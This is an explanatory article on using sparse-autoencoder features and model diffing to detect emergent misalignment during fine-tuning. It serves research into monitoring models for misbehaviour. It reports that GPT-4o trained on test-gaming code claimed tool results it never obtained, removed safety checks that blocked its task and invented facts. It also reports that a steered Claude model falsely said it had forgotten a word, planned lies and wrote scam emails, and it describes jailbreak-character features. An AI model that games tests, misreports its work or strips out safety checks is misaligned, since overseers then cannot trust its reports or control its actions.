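# Using Interpretable Features to Monitor Fine-Tuning and to Test Language Models for Safety

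## What features are, and what was proposed in 2024

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining the computations inside it. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, researchers can pick out *features*, which are patterns in the model's internal numbers that correspond to concepts a person can name, such as flattery, the Golden Gate Bridge or insecure computer code. In May 2024 the AI company Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in public use, and suggested that developers might use them to make models safer, for instance by monitoring a model for signs of dangerous behaviour or searching a finished model for problems that ordinary testing misses.

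### Activations, and why single neurons are hard to read

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The tokens pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's *activation* at that layer. In a large model, this list contains several thousand numbers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, so an activation taken from the residual stream halfway through the model is the sum of what all the earlier layers have computed.

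Examining these computations one neuron at a time works badly, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things and a single concept usually involves many neurons at once. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its output is a single number. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In an image-recognition network, another neuron responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

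A common explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of possible activations and has more concepts to represent than the space has dimensions. A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these as long as few concepts occur at once and a little interference does no harm. There is then no reason to expect the directions to line up with neurons, or with single positions in the list of numbers. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) makes this point about the residual stream.

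Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether features simply duplicate individual neurons in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the full account of Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. They compared a random sample of the features they had found with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of these features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. A feature is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a nameable concept, and it is usually not equivalent to a single neuron.

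### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows the directions in advance, so researchers find them by training a second, much simpler network on a large collection of the model's activations. This network, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), learns to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a very large set, called its *dictionary*.

It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a strength $f_i$ for each feature $i$ (many papers call this strength the "feature activation"):

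$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are numbers that the SAE learns, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ gives the direction of feature $i$, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a learned constant. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over the collected activations:

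$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to the strength of each feature in use, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ because otherwise the SAE could make every strength tiny and every direction vector long, and so reconstruct well with almost no penalty.

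A toy example shows what the penalty does. Suppose activations have only two numbers and the dictionary has three features, each with a direction of length 1: cookery (1, 0), law (0, 1) and flattery (0.6, 0.8). Let the encoder weights equal the directions, the biases $b_i$ be −5, −5 and −0.2, $\mathbf{b}$ be zero, and $\lambda$ be 0.4. Now take the activation (3, 4).

- Cookery gets ReLU(3 − 5) = 0, and law gets ReLU(4 − 5) = 0.
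- Flattery gets ReLU(0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 − 0.2) = 4.8.
- The reconstruction is 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84).
- The error is 0.12² + 0.16² = 0.04, the penalty is 0.4 × 4.8 = 1.92, and the loss is 1.96.

The SAE could instead have described the same activation as 3 units of cookery plus 4 of law. That reconstruction is perfect, but its penalty is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, so the SAE uses the single feature. A person inspecting the result sees "flattery", whereas they might have inferred a mixture of cookery and law from the raw numbers.

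The example also shows a known defect, which is that training underestimates a feature's strength. The true strength of flattery in (3, 4) is 5, but a strength of 5 would give a loss of 2.0, slightly worse than 1.96, so training settles on the lower value. Templeton and colleagues call this "shrinkage" and thought it significantly harmed their results. Newer designs avoid the penalty on strength that causes it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, describes the top-k SAE, which keeps the *k* largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero. This limits the number of active features directly, so no penalty on their strengths is needed. The JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets any strength below it to zero.

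A deeper problem with all these designs is that the loss measures only reconstruction and sparsity, while researchers want features that people can understand. Templeton and colleagues found low loss a useful proxy, but they had no independent way to tell a good dictionary from a bad one.

Researchers can use the dictionary to change a model's activations as well as to observe them. *Steering* means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs to strengthen the concept, or subtracting it to weaken the concept. In the toy case, adding two units of flattery turns (3, 4) into (4.2, 5.6). *Ablation* means removing the direction from the activations, so that later layers receive nothing along it. Both operations test whether a feature affects what the model does, which researchers cannot determine from observation alone.

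### Claude 3 Sonnet, May 2024

Anthropic first tried the method on a very small language model. *Towards monosemanticity*, published in October 2023, split a layer of 512 neurons in that model into more than 4,000 features. It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model until the Claude 3 Sonnet project showed that it did.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were "dead", meaning that they never became active over a sample of ten million tokens.

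The team named each feature by looking at the texts that activated it most strongly. For a handful of features, they then asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well the name fitted the text at about a thousand points where the feature was active. The name fitted well where activity was strong and less well where it was weak. It proved much harder to measure whether a feature activates every time its concept appears, so the team left that to later work, although it matters more for using a feature as an alarm.

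Concepts that were common in the training text nearly always had a feature in the dictionaries, but rare ones often did not. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs on request, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. The team estimated that a dictionary would need around a billion live features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. They thought finding every feature in the model by these methods would take much more computing power than training the model had.

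Many of the features they did find were relevant to safety. These included features for security holes and backdoors in code, slurs, gender bias, sycophantic praise, secrecy, manipulation, biding one's time while hiding one's strength, scam emails and developing biological weapons. Some features were abstract. For example, the feature for unsafe code was also active on pictures of people getting past security measures, although the team had trained the SAE only on text.

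The team then steered the model by "clamping" individual features, which means holding each one at a chosen strength whatever the input. The table gives each setting as a multiple of the highest strength observed in ordinary text.

| Feature | Setting | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10× | Described itself as the bridge |
| Unsafe code | 5× | Wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a classic security hole |
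| Sycophantic praise | 5× | Called a user who claimed to have coined "Stop and smell the roses" an unmatched genius |
| Secrecy | 5× | Planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user |
| Scam emails | 10× | Wrote a scam email that it normally refused to write |
| Hatred and slurs | 20× | Alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |
| AI assistant | −2× | Answered that it was a person |

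In one case, clamping a feature changed bad behaviour to good. When a user asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, the model replied that it had done so. This was false, because a model of this type cannot delete a word from the conversation. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the reply. Clamping that feature to twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also worked.

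These demonstrations show that the features influence behaviour in the direction their names suggest. But they are single examples, mostly with features set well outside their normal range. The team noted that a model that produces hateful text when a feature is set to twenty times its maximum would not necessarily produce any in normal operation.

Templeton and colleagues also compared features with a simpler alternative. Using the same few example prompts that had led them to a feature, they computed a direction by subtracting the activations on prompts that did not show the concept from the activations on prompts that did. They could not interpret these directions, and in most cases steering with them failed. They limited this conclusion to the situation they had tested, with only a handful of examples per concept. They claimed that dictionaries are convenient, because one expensive training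 run yields millions of directions, and that some of these directions, like the internal-conflict feature, are ones nobody would have thought to look for.

### The proposals

Anthropic's public summary of the work set out five possible uses. Developers might monitor AI systems for dangerous behaviours such as deceiving the user, steer models towards better outcomes, for instance by reducing bias, or remove certain dangerous subject matter from a model entirely. They might also study what safety training changes inside a model to find the gaps it leaves. The summary's example was Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against a written set of principles. Finally, features might serve as a "test set for safety".

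That last phrase comes from ordinary machine learning, where a test set is data that developers keep out of training so they can check whether a model has learned something general. The worry is that safety training works on visible behaviour. A developer sees a bad answer and trains the model until the bad answers stop, and after that, talking to the model can't show whether the underlying problem remains. Inspecting the model's internals would provide separate evidence, provided that training had not also worked on the internals. The inspection would have to hold up in situations unlike those the SAE had learned from, and Templeton and colleagues saw two encouraging signs of this. Their features carried over from text to images, and a feature for an abstract topic was often active on concrete instances of it.

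The paper closed with a list of questions to study next. Two were which features are active during a jailbreak, when a user tricks a model into ignoring its rules, and which are active in a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave well until a trigger appears. Another was whether suppressing the right features could give high assurance that a model will not help with chemical or biological weapons. The last was whether features could reveal that further training had made undesirable behaviour more likely.

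These were all proposals for future work. Templeton and colleagues wrote that the work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", only that many looked as if they might be. They warned that a model can represent lying without ever lying. Anthropic also acknowledged that the same method might make models more harmful, but said that people with access to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) already had much simpler ways to remove its safeguards.

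### Fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a model that has already been through its main training. Companies do it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and their customers do it to adapt the assistant to a particular job.

In *supervised* fine-tuning the developer supplies example requests with the desired answers. For each token of an answer, the model assigns a probability to the correct token given everything before it, and training adjusts the model to raise that probability. The quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss:

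$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid \text{request}, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the answer. Developers commonly leave the user's words out of the sum, so that the model learns only to write the answers.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers instead of imitating supplied ones. A grader scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A score contains far less information than a full written answer, so the model has more freedom in how it gets a high score.

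Changing every weight in a large model is expensive, and many developers and researchers use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The matrix $B$ has only $r$ columns, and $A$ has only $r$ rows. The number $r$ is the rank, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, the correction requires training about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many.

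During a training run, developers save copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, at regular intervals. They can use these later to find out when something changed.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), describes the training data as 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each with an answer that contained a security hole. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers carried no warning. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment*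 (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the original authors.

In two control experiments, models did not show the effect when they were fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The second result suggests that the apparent intent behind the insecure code mattered, not just the code itself. Dubiński and colleagues later found, however, that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version does misbehave when a test question resembles the training requests.

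The effect is real but varies with the model and the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate of misaligned answers in the original study was 20% on eight questions selected afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6% on the 48 questions chosen in advance. They reproduced the finding in GPT-4o, but of twelve open models they trained on insecure code, only two became misaligned in both runs, and each of those had more than 200 billion parameters (learned weights). Training on reckless medical advice had a stronger effect and affected all twelve, though its subject is also closer to the test questions on safety and harm. Partly to deal with such overlaps, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, propose a strict definition of the effect: fine-tuning must cause the increase in bad behaviour,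 both the question and the answer must fall outside the subject of the training data, and the behaviour must not be just a loss of competence.

A developer who watches only the training loss will not notice any of this. The loss measures how well the model predicts the training answers, which in the insecure-code data are flawed programs. It falls as the model gets better at writing them, and it does not depend on how the model would reply to a user who is bored or short of money. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment grew as the training loss fell in most of their runs. They also tried several ways of varying the learning rate during training, but none gave equally low loss with clearly better behaviour.

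Harmless training also lowers the loss, which limits that correlation's use as a warning signal. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested how well the loss predicts misalignment. They built a predictor from the training loss of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and applied it to 468 checkpoints from unseen datasets. In 217 of these checkpoints, the model gave misaligned answers more than 6% of the time. The predictor missed 102 of those 217 (47%) and raised false alarms on 15.9% of the safe checkpoints.

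The timing does not help either. In the runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment from insecure code, the models had learned on average 93% of the coding task before any misalignment was detectable. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open model, that point came at step 8 of 40. The model's behaviour deteriorated sharply afterwards, when it had almost nothing left to learn about the task.

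The alternative is to question the model directly at each checkpoint. This is slow and costly, and it works only if the testers ask the right questions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversation. The models gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When the researchers repeated the questions with an instruction to format the reply as a Python string, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

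## Comparing features before and after fine-tuning

A developer who does not know which questions to ask a fine-tuned model can instead examine what fine-tuning changed inside it. *Model diffing* compares the internals of two versions of a model. With a sparse autoencoder, it produces a list of features and how much the average strength of each one changed. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used such a list to find features that cause emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, and other groups have since found similar features in open models. Their experiments also show that the features at the top of the list are often not the ones that cause the misalignment.

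### The procedure

The comparison needs two versions of a model, a set of prompts and one dictionary that serves for both versions. In the simplest form, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes as a baseline, researchers train the SAE on the original model alone and then leave it fixed. (Some methods retrain the dictionary to follow the changed model.) The rest of the procedure, as Wang and colleagues set it out, goes as follows:

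1. Run both models on the same prompts and record the strength of every feature at every token.
2. For each model, average each feature over all tokens and prompts. Subtract the "before" average from the "after" average.
3. Rank the features by how much they increased.
4. Steer with the top candidates. If a feature causes the behaviour, adding its direction to the original model should produce the behaviour, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model should reduce it.
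5. Interpret the features that pass, mainly by reading the texts that activate them most strongly.

In symbols, let $E$ be the set of prompts, $n_p$ the number of tokens in prompt $p$, and $\mathbf{x}_{p,t}$ the model's activation at token $t$ of that prompt. The average strength of feature $i$ in one model is

$$Z_i = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{p \in E}\frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{t=1}^{n_p} f_i(\mathbf{x}_{p,t})$$

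and the *activation shift* is the difference between the two models:

$$\Delta_i = Z_i^{\text{after}} - Z_i^{\text{before}}$$

In this example with invented numbers, a company fine-tunes a model on bad car-repair advice and compares it with the original on two prompts. In the fine-tuned model, a feature for the speech of fictional villains has strengths 0, 0, 0.8 and 0 on the four tokens of the first prompt, an average of 0.2. On the five tokens of the second prompt, it has strengths 0, 0.6, 0, 0.6 and 0, an average of 0.24. Its overall average is 0.22. In the original model the average is 0.02, so the shift is +0.20. The company calculates the shift for every other feature in the same way, then steers the original model with each of the four features below.

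| Feature (invented) | Before | After | Shift | Misaligned answers when added to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered lists | 0.50 | 1.40 | +0.90 | 0% |
| Sarcasm | 0.10 | 0.50 | +0.40 | 3% |
| Villain's speech | 0.02 | 0.22 | +0.20 | 40% |
| Practical advice | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.50 | 0% |

The numbered-list feature ranks first only because the repair advice was written in numbered steps. The villain feature ranks third but has by far the largest effect on behaviour. Step 4 is needed because, as *BLOCK-EM* (2026) states, "Activation shifts alone are only correlational".

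The ranking determines which features are tested by steering. Testing every feature would be safer, but steering is slow because the model has to write many answers for a grader to score. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that testing one feature at one strength took 40 to 90 minutes on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. At 40 minutes each, testing a dictionary of 131,072 features one at a time would take about ten years.

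### The GPT-4o study

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. Every set of wrong answers, but no set of correct ones, led to emergent misalignment when used for fine-tuning.

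The researchers trained the SAE on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, the raw text predictor from which OpenAI made the assistant. They guessed that the concepts governing how a model generalises form during pre-training. The SAE had 2.1 million features, of which at most 64 could be active on any one token. The prompts were 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.

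The team then cut the list down:

- **From 2.1 million to 1,000.** They kept the features with the largest increase, averaged over nine misaligned models.
- **From 1,000 to 40.** They added each feature to the original GPT-4o at one fixed strength and kept those that produced the most misalignment.
- **From 40 to 10.** They tried a range of strengths for each feature, took the highest that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and kept the ten features with the strongest effect.

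The limit on incoherence matters because steering a model hard enough in almost any direction makes its output incoherent, and a grader could mistake some of that output for malicious text. Subtracting the final ten features from the misaligned models also reduced their misalignment, so both adding and subtracting the features provide evidence that they play a causal role.

The strongest of the ten is a feature the team named "toxic persona" (OpenAI's public summary calls it "misaligned persona"). It is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text and on jailbreaks in chat logs, especially jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. Turning this feature up makes GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

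Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, some of them nasty, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the nasty ones because they make such answers more likely. In a further test that supports this explanation, adding the toxic-persona direction to the original model lowered the training loss on all the incorrect-advice datasets and raised it on almost all the correct ones. The explanation may be incomplete. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the fine-tuned model also gets worse at playing any one character consistently.

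In the main experiment, the increase in the toxic-persona feature's activation after fine-tuning perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The test was not fully independent, because nine of the misaligned models had been used to select the feature. Two other results are better evidence of whether the feature could warn a developer about problems that ordinary tests miss.

The first concerns small amounts of bad data. The team mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions, always 6,000 in total. The model gave misaligned answers to the 44 questions only when at least 25% of the data was bad health advice, or at least 75% was insecure code. The toxic-persona feature had already risen substantially at 5%, when the behavioural score was still zero. A developer can infer from this early rise that the data is pushing the model in a direction that leads to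 misbehaviour at higher proportions, though the rise does not prove that the model trained on 5% bad data would ever misbehave.

The other result concerns *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that altered or skipped the tests or hard-coded the expected results. This model also scored 0% on the 44 questions, but its toxic-persona feature was more active than in a control model trained on honest answers. The feature was less active than in the models trained on bad advice. In this case, the team did find misbehaviour outside those questions. Compared with the control, the reward-hacking model more often claimed results from tools it could not use, removed safety checks that blocked its task, and invented facts about events after its training data ended.

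The toxic persona feature did not explain all of this misbehaviour. Adding it to the original GPT-4o increased the sabotage and the invented facts, but not the false claims about tools. The team then repeated the comparison on the cheating model, using the three new tests as prompts, and found a feature for characters who deceive one another. Adding that feature did increase the false claims. A feature chosen for one kind of misbehaviour can therefore become more active alongside another kind without causing it.

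The toxic-persona feature was also not very active when GPT-4o, fine-tuned on human-written answers or code, soon began to write garbled replies, some of which the grader marked as misaligned. The team thinks this is a separate effect, because misaligned answers fell below 1% once they excluded models that were too incoherent. Still, a developer who monitored only this feature would not have noticed that the training had damaged the model.

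### Replications in open models

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, partly repeated the experiment, with several changes to the method, on two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, after fine-tuning each on bad medical advice. They trained SAEs, each with 131,072 features, on the chat models, using ordinary text, conversations and a little misaligned data. They recorded activations only at the last token before the model's reply and took the difference between each model's average activations before and after fine-tuning. They then picked the 200 features whose directions were closest to that difference.

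The researchers found features for evil characters, psychological manipulation, sarcasm and fictional villains among those 200. They chose ten that looked relevant from each model and ablated them at a single layer. The rate of misaligned answers dropped significantly but not to zero, so other features or layers must contribute. The list was fairly stable when they repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, with 145 of the top 200 features for Llama and 158 for Qwen appearing every time.

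These features can make harmless training look harmful if a fine-tuned model is compared only with the original. The ten features also rose when the researchers fine-tuned the models on *good* medical advice, though less than with bad advice. The increase surprised the researchers, who guessed, with very low confidence, that chat training suppresses such features and any further training lets them rise a little.

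Vetter and colleagues, at the University of Bonn, built the remedy into their replication. They used four open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, and three subjects: medicine, law and security. For every model fine-tuned on subtly harmful answers, they fine-tuned a twin on good answers from the same subject, and they measured the shift between the twins:

$$\Delta_i = Z_i^{\text{misaligned}} - Z_i^{\text{aligned}}$$

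Features that become more active simply because the model has seen a lot of medical text do so in both the harmful and the good versions, so they cancel out when the two are compared. The harmful versions gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, depending on the model and the subject, compared with at most 0.4% for the good versions.

Between 7% and 27% of the dictionary's 131,072 features shifted, but a small fraction of those accounted for most of the total change. The team examined the 200 largest increases and the 200 largest decreases for each subject. Most had no obvious connection to alignment and concerned things like the layout of a conversation or particular tokens. Among the rest, in all four models, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play increased, while features for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity decreased.

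The researchers then read the descriptions, picked 25 to 39 promising features per model and steered with them. About 20% of these features produced misalignment in the aligned models. In Gemma 3, adding a single feature for "evil" jailbreak characters made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful data.

To test whether the reading had helped, they also steered three of the models with 50 features drawn at random from the same top 200. The figures below are averages of the highest misalignment rate each feature produced without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

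| Model | Features chosen by description | Random features from the top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

A feature's place in the top 200 is almost no evidence that it causes misalignment. Features with a suitable description are much more likely to cause it, though four out of five of them still did not.

### Where the persona features come from

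Vetter and colleagues also looked for text from which a model might learn these features. The four models' training data is not public, so they ran a million pages from an open collection of web text through the models instead. They ranked the pages by how strongly they activated each of 23 features that had produced misalignment. The top pages included descriptions of villains on fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and cynical or mocking opinion pieces. Some features responded more to tone than to subject, and no single topic made up more than 10% of their top pages.

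Fine-tuning a model on the thousand top pages for a feature raised that feature in 21 of 23 cases but did not produce a coherent, misaligned model. The team tried several versions of the pages for three of the features, including one cleaned up into questions and answers, and the models mostly became incoherent. New question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same pages worked much better, giving up to 10.4% misaligned answers in Gemma 3 with less than 10% incoherence. Similar pairs written from randomly chosen pages gave 4.0%. Both the content and the form of the data seem to matter, although the experiment cannot separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from the effect of the machine-written style.

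Training can increase the activation of a feature known to cause misalignment without making the model coherently misaligned. An increase found during monitoring is therefore a reason to check the model's behaviour, but isn't enough to show that the model is misaligned.

### Why the top of the ranking is not enough

Vetter and colleagues ranked features by how much they shifted during fine-tuning. In all four models, they found no correlation between a feature's rank and how strongly it could produce misalignment, so an auditor who read only the first twenty entries could miss important features. The table lists some of their features with their ranks after training on legal, medical and security data.

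| Model | Feature | Ranks (legal, medical, security) | Misaligned answers when added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak character | 87, 120, 92 | 62.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Sarcastic asides | 30, 24, 32 | 11.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Megalomaniac declarations | 174, 74, 330 | 35.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Sarcastic praise | 4, 4, 5 | 10.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Propagandistic praise | 59, 29, 86 | 24.6% |
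| Llama-3.1-8B | Abusive control | 5, 3, 43 | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ends justify the means | 107, 645, 1430 | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Amoral jailbreak character | 16, 27, 8 | 9.6% |

An auditor who read only the top twenty features for Gemma 3 would have missed all nine that the team found to produce misalignment in that model, whichever subject the training data came from. With Gemma 2, the auditor would have seen sarcasm in fourth or fifth place and might have concluded that the model had become rude. Features much further down the list could make that model declare itself a god. The team steered only with features that had already made the shortlist, so the finding does not show that a feature ranked 50,000th is as likely to matter as one ranked 50th.

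Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, found the same thing when they studied why models make more factual errors after fine-tuning on facts they did not know before. They prepared seven training sets in which the share of unknown facts rose from 0% to 100%, and looked for features that rose or fell steadily across the series. This method and a simple ranking by the difference between the 0% and 100% sets agreed on only 18% to 41% of features. When they steered with features that ranked highest by simple difference but had no steady trend, only 11% improved accuracy at all in Llama, 24% in Gemma and 33% in Mistral. The two methods disagreed most on these features, so they do not represent the whole ranking. But five of the twelve best features found by the steady-trend method did not appear in the simple ranking at all.

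Two of the GPT-4o researchers have since acknowledged the problem in their own method. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that ranking by activation shift may drop the most important features before any steering takes place. ("Latent" is another word for a feature.) Their alternative, *attribution*, needs only the misaligned model. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, one misaligned and one not, and estimate how much each feature contributed to each answer:

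$$\delta_{i,t} = -(\mathbf{g}_t \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{x}_t - \bar{\mathbf{x}}) \cdot \mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

The vector $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the gradient of the loss on the answer with respect to the activation $\mathbf{x}_t$, so a small change to $\mathbf{x}_t$ in that direction would make the answer less likely. The vector $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction. A feature gets a high score only if it is more active than usual and its activity makes the answer more likely. The score approximates the effect of setting the feature back to its normal level, without a separate run of the model for each of two million features. The researchers then subtract the score for the good answer from the score for the bad one and average the differences over the pairs.

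In a test with 35 pairs from a model trained on false health information, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by activation shift did. The features chosen by attribution also had a larger average effect. The result was the same for a model that sometimes wrongly endorsed users' beliefs. Attribution requires examples of the bad behaviour, so it can only explain problems that someone has already seen.

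Features that become less active after fine-tuning can also be informative. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, the feature that fell most in the misaligned GPT-4o models was one for clear, practical explanation, which is normally active at the start of every assistant reply. Restoring it brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in all the misaligned models. Restoring many of the features that had fallen could repair a misaligned model, but subtracting them from an aligned model did little to corrupt it. An auditor who tests features only by trying to cause misbehaviour would therefore discard them.

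When features are ranked by how much they changed during fine-tuning, the labels of the top twenty are weak evidence about whether training did damage, even if all of them look harmless or one looks sinister. An auditor can do better by comparing the model with a copy fine-tuned on harmless data, reading several hundred entries from both ends of the list, and steering the model with the plausible features in both directions.

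### Searching for an unknown problem

Steering can confirm a feature only if the auditor can measure the behaviour in question. Wang and colleagues acknowledged how much it helped that they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, had questions that brought it out, and had a reliable grader to recognise it. Their fine-tuning was also shorter and far less varied than the ordinary training of a commercial model, so the features behind the misbehaviour were likely to be among those that changed most.

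The researchers therefore ran a partial test without the 44 questions. They measured the shifts on 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset, which any developer would already have, and ranked the features again.

| Feature | Rank on the 44 questions | Rank on the training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Satirical tone | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcastic fictional characters | 55 | 47 |
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
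| Sarcastic bad advice | 89 | 73 |
| Harsh reviews | 269 | 316 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Assorted fiction | 401 | 573 |
| Opposite of common sense | 340 | 795 |
| Fictional conflict | 274 | below 1,000 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

The four strongest features stayed in the top 100, so someone who read all 100 descriptions would have found them, but would still have had to decide that "toxic speech" in 58th place deserved more attention than the 57 entries above it. The team tested only the ranking this way and does not know how the steering step would work without a measure of the behaviour.

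More recent work suggests that the method may not do as well on less convenient cases. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They instilled each quirk by seven training methods, adjusted so that the models showed it about equally often, and checked whether tools that read a model's internals could identify it from prompts on other subjects. Success varied widely with the training method. Most test models of this kind are given their quirk in a separate narrow run after normal training, but success was often lowest when the researchers worked the quirk into normal training instead. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the team left them out of the main results. The models had only about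 a billion parameters, and larger ones may differ. But Dupre la Tour and Mossing also expect rankings by activation shift to turn up fewer causal features after broad fine-tuning, when a model is learning many things at once.

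## Whether a feature keeps its meaning as the model changes

Wang and colleagues applied the dictionary they had trained on the base model to every fine-tuned version of GPT-4o. When a feature's average strength rises between two versions, the model may be using the concept more, fine-tuning may have changed what the feature's direction represents, or the dictionary may no longer fit the model's activations. Experiments so far suggest that the base model's dictionary usually still fits a fine-tuned model fairly well, but that its features can start to activate in different situations, so an auditor should recheck their labels after fine-tuning.

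### Telling the explanations apart

The simplest check is whether the dictionary still rebuilds the activations accurately. Researchers often measure this by the *fraction of variance unexplained*:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\sum \|\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the dictionary's reconstruction of an activation $\mathbf{x}$, and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation. A value of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than always guessing the average. If the value is much higher for the new version of the model on the same text, the dictionary fits that version badly.

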